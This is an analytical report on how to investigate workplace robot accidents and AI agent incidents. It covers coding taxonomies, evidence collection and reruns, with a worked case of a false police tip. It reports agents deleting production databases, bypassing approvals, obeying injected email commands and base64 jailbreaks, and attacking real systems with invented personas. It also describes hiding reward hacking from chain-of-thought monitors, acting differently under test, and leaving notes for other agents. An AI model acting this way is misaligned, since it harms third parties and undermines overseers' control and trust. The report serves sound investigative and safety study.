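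The "secondary source" field, which records another object that contributed, is the closest the codes come to a cause. In an example from CDC's *Coding Selection Rules*, a worker slips on ice in a parking lot and breaks her wrist. The parking lot is the source and the ice is the secondary source. But the field is for objects and substances, so a coder can't use it to record missing training or a decision to stop only one zone of a production line.

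When two kinds of event fit, the coder must choose the one ranked higher in a fixed order. Transportation incidents rank above falls, which rank above contact with equipment. If a robot arm knocks a worker off a platform, the coder would therefore probably record a fall.

Under another rule, coders who can't tell whether a moving or a stationary object did the damage must name the moving one. In the 1984 die-casting death, that would be the robot. The steel pole that trapped the operator might not be recorded, because coders leave out objects that inflict an injury without contributing to the event.

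These rules lose a lot of detail, but they make the codes consistent. Clerks in different states can apply them to a few lines of text and usually expect to reach the same answer. They could not expect to agree on a question such as why the worker went in.

### Root causes of 369 Korean accidents

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* tries to explain why accidents happened. It covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, using the Korean labour ministry's statistics and investigation reports by the country's occupational safety agency. The records describe the time, place, people and work, and give a direct cause.

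The researchers used the Systematic Cause Analysis Technique (SCAT), a method from the risk-management company Det Norske Veritas, to find the root causes behind the direct ones. An analyst using SCAT classifies the direct cause as unsafe behaviour or an unsafe condition, then looks for root causes among personal factors, such as inadequate physical or mental capability, and job and system factors, such as leadership, work standards and communication.

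Unsafe behaviour was the direct cause of 237 accidents (64%), mostly entering a dangerous place or reaching a dangerous part (148) and excessive movement (63). In the other 132, the direct cause was an unsafe condition, such as maloperation (35), troubleshooting (29) and faulty correction or breakdown (26).

The boundary between behaviour and conditions is odd. Troubleshooting counts as a condition, although it is something a person does. "Unsafe behaviour" isn't always the victim's, because it includes "random operation by others" (13 accidents), which would presumably cover a death in which a coworker resets the machine.

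The root-cause figures are harder to interpret because it is unclear what the paper counts as a case. It lists 335 cases of "improper physical capability", 219 of improper mental stress and 80 of improper physical stress. If a case is an accident, more than nine in ten accidents involved someone physically unsuited to the task, which is hard to believe. If a case is one mention of a cause, and an accident can have several, the figures can't be turned into shares of accidents.

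The paper concludes that psychological and personal traits were among the causes in two-thirds of the injuries. Its closest figure is the 64% that involved unsafe behaviour, but entering a dangerous place is an act, not a trait. The researchers connect the two by suggesting that workers enter because of heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. Employers set workloads and deadlines, so these would fit at least as well under job factors. Coding the resulting haste as mental stress attributes the problem to the worker instead of the plant, which points towards a different remedy.

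The researchers also examined three risk assessments from Korean electronics companies, which listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical. The researchers argue that the assessments ignored workers' psychology and the organisation of work. This criticism is fair for most of the content, although one assessment listed four managerial hazards.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not relate the causes to workers' age, job position or type of employment. They do not report checking whether a second analyst would have chosen the same root causes. They also mistakenly give 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, although their data begin in 2009.

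Even the share of accidents during maintenance depends on how researchers define maintenance. The Korean figure is 43%, compared with 59% of the deaths in Layne's study. But these percentages measure different things, because the Korean researchers counted removing a foreign object from a running robot as "operation", while Layne counted clearing a jam as maintenance.

### Looking beyond the worker

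The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use, makes it harder to stop at the worker because it has categories for the people higher up. Ezell and colleagues list its four levels. Regina Elsea's death at Ajin has an example of each:

- **Unsafe acts**, such as skill-based errors. Elsea entered the robot cell without lockout.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts**, such as environmental factors. Bolts often got stuck in Robot 23, and nobody from maintenance came.
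- **Unsafe supervision**, such as planning inappropriate operations. Supervisors watched workers enter cells without lockout and did not stop them.
- **Organisational influences**, such as the organisation's processes. Ajin had known for at least two years that its supervisors did not enforce lockout effectively.

An investigator who fills in only the top line of this list can see that the other three are empty, which is an advantage over a citation or an injury code. A disadvantage for robot cases is that the levels describe one organisation, usually the employer. Prodomax's decision to have Holbrook's line stop zone by zone has no obvious place in them. A coder could enter it as a precondition, but that would make a design team's choice look like a feature of the surroundings.

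Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the controls instead. Her approach, called STAMP, attributes an accident to controls that did not keep a process within safe limits. The investigator draws a diagram of who or what controls what, such as a regulator controlling a plant, managers controlling the work, and a computer controlling an arm. For each controller, the investigator asks which unsafe command it gave, or which necessary one it did not give, and why that made sense given the information it had.

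That information is the controller's "process model", its picture of what it controls. A technician has one in her head, and a robot's computer in its stored data. On the most likely account of Holbrook's death, the computer had registered a fixture as empty when it still held a hitch. Holbrook may have believed that the robots in the next zone had stopped. Leveson's method treats both as the same kind of failure, a process model that did not match the production line. An investigator can then ask what would have corrected each model.

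Because every case produces its own diagram, the method suits an inquiry into one death better than a comparison of hundreds. HFACS is better for such comparisons because its categories are fixed.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's terms to AI agents. In one scenario, an agent flags conversations that contain certain keywords. The person in charge asks for a reason with each flag, but the agent ignores the requests because its designers optimised it only for flagging. The paper classes this as an improperly executed control action and lists a flawed process model among the causes. The scenario shows how the terms could apply, but it is not evidence that they help with a real incident.

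### A scheme for agents

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up a supposed genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
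- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use: the definition of the task, the tools and the information available. A customer support agent may give generic advice because a limit on requests keeps it from looking up the customer's orders.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. They are the closest to the harm, and arise from the other two groups.

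The paper illustrates the four cognitive errors with a coding agent that adds payments to a website. The agent could overlook existing code (observation) or fail to realise that a subscription needs recurring billing (understanding). It could also build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution). An appendix divides the three groups into 46 more specific causes.

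The groups overlap, as Ezell and colleagues admit. For example, a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of the task. They advise putting such a factor wherever it best helps to identify a remedy. This is sensible within one investigation but bad for counting causes across investigations, because two coders with different remedies in mind will put the same factor in different groups.

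The categories also overlap in the paper's examples, where an agent's inability to see all the error messages from its code is a scaffolding problem in one passage and a tool problem in another. The main text includes giving an agent more access than its task needs as a cause, but the appendix omits it.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that omission would matter. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains, but that also allowed it to delete production data. Someone classifying the incident using only the appendix would have no category for the token's excessive permissions, which were the easiest cause to correct.

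The scheme has no group for the organisation either, although it draws on methods that include one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) restates the three groups and adds questions about institutional choices, such as whether the company using the agent ignored warnings from tests.

An outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 shows why these questions are needed. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it began working on a bug, bypassed the usual two-person approval, and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Ezell and colleagues' scheme can record the inherited access as a problem with tools. But this was at least the second such disruption within months, and HFACS has a level for Amazon's delay in tightening its review requirements, which it did only afterwards.

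### Coding the forklift death twice

Both schemes can classify the death of a dock coordinator killed by a driverless forklift in Washington State, because it involved an employee and a machine acting by itself. Treating the forklift as an AI agent is an experiment, since it followed a fixed program and had no language model. The codes below are inferences from the Washington State FACE Program's account.

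| Finding | HFACS | Agent scheme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator reached under the forks without pressing the emergency stop | Unsafe act | No category | Inferred from his position and coworkers' statements |
| Strips of plastic often set off the alarms | Precondition | Contextual factor | Coworkers' statements |
| The sensors did not cover the place where he bent or knelt | Precondition | System factor; observation error | Inferred |
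| The forklift resumed once the sensors were clear | Precondition | System factor; understanding error | Manufacturer's manual |
| Nobody checked that workers used the emergency stop | Unsafe supervision | No category | Guess, from the advice to make spot checks |
| Company procedures left out the manufacturer's requirements | Organisational influence | No category | Guess, from the advice to add them |

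HFACS draws attention to the employer's part in the accident. The coder must also decide whether the coordinator made an error or committed a violation, which in HFACS means knowingly breaking a rule. Signs on the vehicle warned workers not to stand under raised forks, so he may well have known that rule. It is unclear whether he knew he had to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. If he did not, a coder who chose "violation" would be blaming him for ignoring an instruction he had never received.

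HFACS obscures the role of design. It classifies the gap in the sensors' coverage and the automatic restart as preconditions, alongside the loose plastic. A manager reading a table of such codes could easily conclude that the forklift was just a background condition.

The agent scheme reverses this. It separates the program, which the manufacturer could change, from the plastic, which the plant could clear up. But it has no category for the dead man's decision, his training or his supervisors. The same problem would arise in an incident where an employee approved an agent's harmful action. The approval might fit under "context", but that category would also include a slow website.

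The two upper levels of HFACS also have the weakest evidence, because they rest only on the recommendations in a Washington State FACE Program slideshow. Investigators sometimes recommend a measure that the employer already had, as happened with lockout in the Nebraska case. A coder who feels obliged to fill every level may record a recommendation as a finding.

### Does "cognitive error" explain anything?

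The table lists the forklift's restart as both a system factor and an understanding error. The second label adds nothing, because the program moved the forks when the sensors were clear, and calling this a misunderstanding only describes the program in human terms. This is obvious with a forklift because an engineer can look up the rule it followed. Engineers usually can't do this with a language model, so the label looks more like an explanation.

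Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as observable flaws in what an agent does or produces. They do not claim that agents think like people, and they intend the categories to suggest hypotheses. A label can do this only if it gives investigators reason to expect something beyond the act it describes.

Some models normally refuse a harmful request but comply when the user writes it in base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues call this a failure of understanding, because the model doesn't recognise the encoded request as harmful. If this is right, other disguises that keep the meaning, such as a less common language, should also work. An investigator can test these, and if only base64 worked, the label would be too broad.

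In other cases the label is circular. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The appendix's category "incorrect selection and/or prioritization of goals" seems to fit. But if the deletion is the only evidence of wrong priorities, the label explains nothing, since any disobedient act would qualify.

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, lies in between. Ezell and colleagues offer two possibilities: Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public facts fit both. An investigator with access to the same version of Copilot could repeat the attack with the email clearly marked as coming from a stranger. If Copilot then ignored the commands, it had probably failed to tell them apart from the user's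 requests, and better marking would help. If it still obeyed them, marking would not be enough.

An agent's own explanation can't settle such questions. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". A model can produce a confession like this from the preceding conversation, whatever caused the deletion. Any reasoning the model wrote before acting is better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always match how the model reached its output.

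Investigators of human accidents use labels that explain nothing, too. Seminar slides from the Washington State FACE Program present the forklift death alongside headings such as "Situational Awareness". Saying that the coordinator lacked situational awareness would only repeat that he didn't know the forks were about to come down.

A cognitive label is best used as a hypothesis. A coder should record it as a cause only if there is evidence for it apart from the harmful act; otherwise, "unknown" is the more accurate code.

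### Schemes built from real incidents

Researchers have proposed many taxonomies for AI incidents but have not settled on one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts several taxonomies, with none designated as the standard. One of them, from MIT, sorts causes by the entity responsible, intent and timing.

Broad categories can hide the same differences that the US injury codes hide. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A coarse taxonomy could put both crashes under the same harm and technical cause.

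Two agent-specific taxonomies from 2026 classify hundreds of cases. For one of them, Wang and colleagues derived 12 "failure modes" from 695 incidents in two public databases and grouped them into three stages: while the agent is working, once something has gone wrong, and over long use. Their categories describe what the people involved could see, stop or undo. The Replit deletion is an example of "insufficient control", because the user had no effective way to constrain the agent. The PocketOS deletion is an example of "no timely intervention".

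This avoids the problem with cognitive labels, because a coder needs only observable evidence, not an inference about why the agent acted. But an engineer can't determine from the code alone what to change in the model, because a freeze that disappeared from the agent's inputs and one that the agent disregarded would both count as insufficient control.

To check their coverage, Wang and colleagues sampled 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories. This is good evidence that the 12 modes cover what the public databases contain. It is weaker evidence about agents in the sense used here, because 65% of the 695 incidents involved low autonomy, and some concerned chatbots or smart speakers.

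They also argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the model. The PocketOS token supports this. But they excluded 68 candidates in which the failure did not arise between the agent and people, so their selection already favoured causes of this kind. Running the same model in different set-ups would test the claim more directly, but they did not do this.

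*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes 487 public disclosures, with separate fields for who acted, how the event became public, what mechanism was involved and whether anyone suffered harm. The last field prevents a successful security test from counting as damage. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm.

The registry's fields also show a gap in how developers test agents. The registry has 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused harm, while all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, involve an attacker's instructions. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence the selection of cases, although this finding draws attention to failures that aren't attacks.

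The registry lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown" in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources contain no information on whether safeguards worked. Better categories can't fill these gaps, because the public reports don't contain the facts. Ezell and colleagues' scheme would have the same problem, since most of its system factors require records that only the developer has.

### How far coders agree

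A taxonomy is of little use for comparing cases if two people code the same case differently. Researchers test this by having coders work independently, and often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find worker error in 90% of cases. If they assigned that label at random at the same rate, they would agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the coders actually agree on 91% of cases, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

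Wang and colleagues had two coders independently code 139 of their incidents. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for the level of autonomy. However, the coders were also the researchers who had developed the definitions, through more than sixteen rounds of revision. An inspector new to the codebook would probably agree with them less often.

Kumar and colleagues give no such figure. Their second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so they rightly decline to present the result as independent agreement. They flagged 113 records (23%) in which it was debatable who or what had acted. From their totals, these include 65 of the 380 records coded as the agent's act (17%) and 48 of the other 107 (45%). Records were more often doubtful when a person or an attacker shared the action, and the choice of code most affects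 who gets the blame in those cases.

Agreement is probably harder when a failure has causes at several levels. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) judged that 82% of documented failures of agents in production involved more than one layer of their scheme, which has separate layers for the single agent and the people working with it, among others. Two coders could agree on every fact of such a failure and still choose different main causes. Similarly, NIOSH staff ranked the victim's behaviour differently in different accounts of the 1984 die-casting death.

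Even perfect agreement between Wang and colleagues' coders (a kappa of 1) would not show that their codes were correct, because both coders read the same public reports. If a journalist wrote that an agent had ignored a command to stop, when the command had never reached it, both coders would choose the same wrong category.

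## What to collect after an AI agent incident

Public reports rarely include an agent's own records. An investigator has to get them from the company that built the agent, whoever was using it, and the websites it acted on. Some of these records may disappear within weeks.

Two inquiries from the summer of 2026 show what this involves. Both concerned tests of hacking skill in which agents attacked real targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests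 that should have had no internet connection. It published a first account in July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and withdrew part of its explanation in September.

### The order of work

The order below is inferred from these two inquiries, the FACE site visits and what Ezell and colleagues ask companies to record.

1. Stop the agent from doing more harm, but copy its records before anyone deletes or repairs anything.
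2. Preserve the exact version of the model and the scaffolding, with their settings.
3. Collect the logs, including those of outside services.
4. Interview the people who set the task, granted access, approved actions or stopped the agent.
5. Reconstruct the sequence of events, and mark which steps a record establishes and which are guesses.
6. Rerun the situation, changing one factor at a time.

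Investigators should first collect the evidence likely to be lost soonest. They should read the logs before interviewing people, because knowing what the agent did helps them ask better questions. But if a company takes weeks to hand over its logs, they should hold a short first interview before the logs arrive.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run of the test and isolated the machines. Isolating a machine cuts its connections but leaves its files in place, so it is a better first step than wiping the machine. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, not only the one that triggered the alert, and found unauthorised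 actions in ten.

AISI also worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agent had left there. This protects other users, but the fake accounts and messages are also evidence, so someone should save dated copies first. Deleting the agent's account may also delete the list of its permissions. Suspending the account stops the agent just as well and keeps the list.

Investigators of fatal robot accidents often arrived after the employer had changed the scene. In Ionia, somebody rewrote the production line's program within hours of Wanda Holbrook's death. A company with a faulty agent has less excuse for losing the original version, because copying the old prompt, code and permissions before repairing it usually takes minutes.

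### Three groups of information

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They also distinguish what the first incident report should include from what developers and deployers (the companies that offer an agent to users) should keep and provide on request.

| Group | What it helps to explain | First report | Kept for investigators |
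|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent received, wrote and did | Redacted logs, or relevant parts with nothing sensitive in them | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, locations and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Whether training, an update or the scaffolding made the failure likely | Exact version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documentation | Training data and methods, test results, a log of changes, scaffolding code, secure access to the model |
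| Tool information | Whether tools or permissions contributed | Each tool's version, possible actions, instructions, access requirements and data collection | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

A user who reports an incident will have little of this information, so the developer has to add the rest. A conversation identifier can be enough to find it. People who report a problem to OpenAI can include one, which lets the company look up the matching logs.

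Ezell and colleagues match the records in an activity log to three kinds of cause. The developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding's logs help to identify system factors, while the user's request and the web pages the agent read help to identify contextual factors. The model's reasoning and actions can help to identify both of these, as well as cognitive errors. The matching is too strict in excluding the user's request as evidence on cognitive errors, because investigators cannot judge whether an agent misunderstood an instruction without reading it.

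The settings matter mainly for reruns. They include the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the "seed", the number that starts the random process.

An investigator can use a log of changes to find a recent update, but the log may not be enough to identify the cause. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesized that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who checked each change separately could have found no fault in any of them.

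The tool information would have been the most useful group in the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's access token allowed far more than its purpose required. Ezell and colleagues want the first report to state which actions a tool makes possible. A description of the tool's purpose alone would have missed the token's excess access.

The state of a tool can settle smaller disputes. If an agent orders two printers instead of one, the contents of the shopping cart before it started would show whether the user had already added one. An activity log may not contain this, because a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which do not show what the user agreed to or changed in an earlier session.

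### What only people can tell

Investigators need interviews as well as logs. Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection because of what the company called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Network records could show that the connection was open, but somebody had to ask each company what it thought the other had closed. Similarly, when a coworker resets a robot with a person inside the cell, the control panel can record the reset but not what the coworker knew.

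People can also explain old decisions that would not appear in any log of the July runs. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

Users know which accounts they connected, how they set up their browser and what software was on their computer. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask for these details, as other software makers do, and let users decline. Investigators should ask users what they expected the agent to do before showing them the log, because people who have read an account of an event tend to remember the event as the account describes it.

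### Reconstructing a very long record

Robot investigators usually had too little evidence of the last minutes, whereas an agent investigator may have far more than one person can read. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the AI evaluation group Apollo put the written reasoning in one attempt from the AISI case at roughly 100 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read it.

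A model can't take in a record of that length at once either, so the scaffolding periodically replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. According to Schoen, the agent fixed on two real people who had nothing to do with the test, apparently after one of many compactions had confused it. An investigator could check this by comparing the summary with the text it replaced. The error arose at compaction if the summary wrongly described the two people as part of the task, and elsewhere if it described them correctly. This check requires keeping both texts, which is a good reason to log each component separately.

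Investigators need software to search records of this size, and the search can miss incidents. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a set that the first search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

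That result is reassuring but depends partly on Claude's reading of other Claude models' records. Anthropic also tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the incident as causing no real harm. Searching only the actions, with the reasoning removed, would be a sensible second check.

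### Why written reasoning is not a confession

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. The reasoning can also rule out a simple explanation, such as that the agent in the AISI case mistook GitHub for a mock-up. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise, and AISI calls the evidence on what it understood mixed.

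A confession is strong evidence when the person knows what they intended and has something to lose by admitting it. A model's written explanation of its action is weaker evidence, because the model has nothing to lose by producing it and the stated reason may not match what caused the action.

Anthropic learned this from its own first account. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, which is what Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's statements alone. Three checks had weakened them:

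- Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from its tools one at a time, without the earlier record. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.
- They edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
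- They asked the model follow-up questions. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The second check is the most persuasive. If the belief in a simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack rarer.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. To estimate this effect, Google analysed an existing run in which training put direct pressure on the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on its new model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts ("reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task as intended) unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.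 Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

The run was small and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

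For an investigator, this makes reasoning that mentions no shortcut weaker evidence that the model took none. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in half its tasks and never mentions one it did not take. With Google's starting figure, about 10% of the tasks whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would still contain one (0.112 / 1.112). With the final figure, about 27% would (0.364 / 1.364). Even then, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning is still worth checking for an open statement of one.

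Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic's training accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of episodes. Investigators should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning of the version involved. They can record the answer in a log of changes.

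### Rerunning the decision

An investigator can restart a copy of an AI agent from a chosen point in the record, change one thing and see what it does, as often as the budget allows. After a robot death, an engineer can run the machine again with a dummy in the victim's place, but nobody can test whether Wanda Holbrook would have used the door if the lowered wall had been higher. Investigators have to answer such but-for questions by reasoning about how the line worked.

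Anthropic did this with the models from its first three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. When staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This supports telling the agent which systems it may access.

Reruns also weakened the evidence that more advanced models respond better. The third model, an internal one and the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In July Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with such a trend, but that it would need more testing to be confident. The same model continued in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

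Sometimes the existing runs already let investigators compare cases with and without a suspected cause. AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. In other runs, the agent overstepped those limits even though it had the instructions it needed. The faulty prompt may have made the behaviour more likely, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

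### How many reruns are enough

If an agent does something harmful in 2% of runs, the chance that it does not happen in any of *n* independent runs is 0.98ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Reruns | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

An investigator who tries to reproduce a behaviour ten times and never sees it has learned very little. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of runs, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if it appears in none of those 149 runs, the true rate could still be just under 2%, or nearly 20,000 harmful runs per million.

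Rates this low occur in practice. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. If the true rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35, another 35 runs would have had a 36% chance of showing no unauthorised actions.

Finding out whether a factor affects a behaviour takes many more runs than seeing the behaviour once. If removing the factor halves the rate from 2% to 1%, an investigator needs about 2,300 runs with it and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs is hardly feasible for an agent that works for ten hours or more at a stretch, as Claude did in these incidents.

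Restarting from a late point in the record, just before the harmful act, takes fewer runs because the behaviour is probably much more common there. If a change reduces its rate from 80% to 30%, about 20 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. But by that point the model's context contains the whole earlier record, including any bad argument the model has already written, so these runs can show what would have stopped the model there but not how it got there.

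### Where a rerun differs from the incident

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, but in the AISI test they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Reruns on the live internet could influence each other in the same way and could also hurt someone.

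The outside systems the agent used will have changed as well. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. An agent that repeated the upload today might face different defences. An investigator can instead play back the responses in the log, but only while the agent repeats its original steps. If it requests a page it did not visit the first time, the log has no response to play back, and someone has to make one up.

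An invented website can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure could overstate how often they would harm a real target. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result would instead understate the risk. A robot's controller can't distinguish a test from real operation, so an engineer who gives it the same sensor signals can expect the same movement.

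A difference between two sets of reruns is more reliable than the rate in either set. If both sets use the same imitation websites and differ only in the wording of the instruction, the artificial surroundings are less likely to explain the difference. They could still matter if the new wording changes how likely the model is to suspect a test.

### Privacy, deletion and records held by others

Activity logs can contain private emails, customer files and passwords, so Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted versions for the first report. Redaction can also remove evidence of the cause. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the harmful instructions were in an email, and an investigator with a log that omitted the email's text would not be able to see how the instructions worked. At least one person on the inquiry needs access to the complete record, under whatever confidentiality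 rules the case requires.

The record of an incident may be deleted before anyone notices the incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the earliest dated from April, so it went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. The fourth incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic could investigate them because they occurred in its own tests and it had kept the transcripts. If they had involved a customer's agent on the default terms, the inputs and outputs would already have been deleted.

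Storing everything for years would create a different danger, because a thief who broke into the archive could take everyone's private data. Ezell and colleagues propose a default storage period that a company extends when an incident needs investigation, and a longer period from the start for riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases through a user's account. This is reasonable, but it depends on guessing correctly which work is risky. They also want strict conditions on who may have a no-storage agreement. A company under such an agreement could keep its own logs, but that would leave the evidence with the party that may have the most to lose from it.

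Outside parties, rather than the developer or the user, hold some of the evidence. An agent's log can show that the agent sent a command to a website, but the website's records may be the only proof of what the command did. The malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, and Mythos 5 used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Investigators can't rely on victims to report intrusions, since the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by its July report had not noticed theirs. Investigators should therefore contact outside parties early and ask them to save their logs, before explaining the whole case or asking for copies.

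Affected organisations may still refuse to cooperate, as nearly three-quarters of the employers that Michigan's FACE programme approached did. Those that cooperate may set conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers a later group of incidents, leaves out the affected organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Promising to leave out such details may persuade an organisation to share its logs.

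## A worked example: the false tip to a police website

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions names almost none of the organisations its models affected. The Philadelphia Police Department is an exception because it disclosed its own case on the day the report appeared. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's account with the police's, which makes this a good case for trying the method.

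### What the model sent

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was working through an automated test that required it to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds, from Anthropic's report, that the website gave no description of a perpetrator. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied.

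According to Hutchinson, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, signing in to sites, opening accounts, entering personal data or submitting anything "destructive". They did not bar it from using forms.

The tip ended up in the website's spam. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026, carried by Fortune). The police then found it in their tip records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

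### The fields of a FACE report

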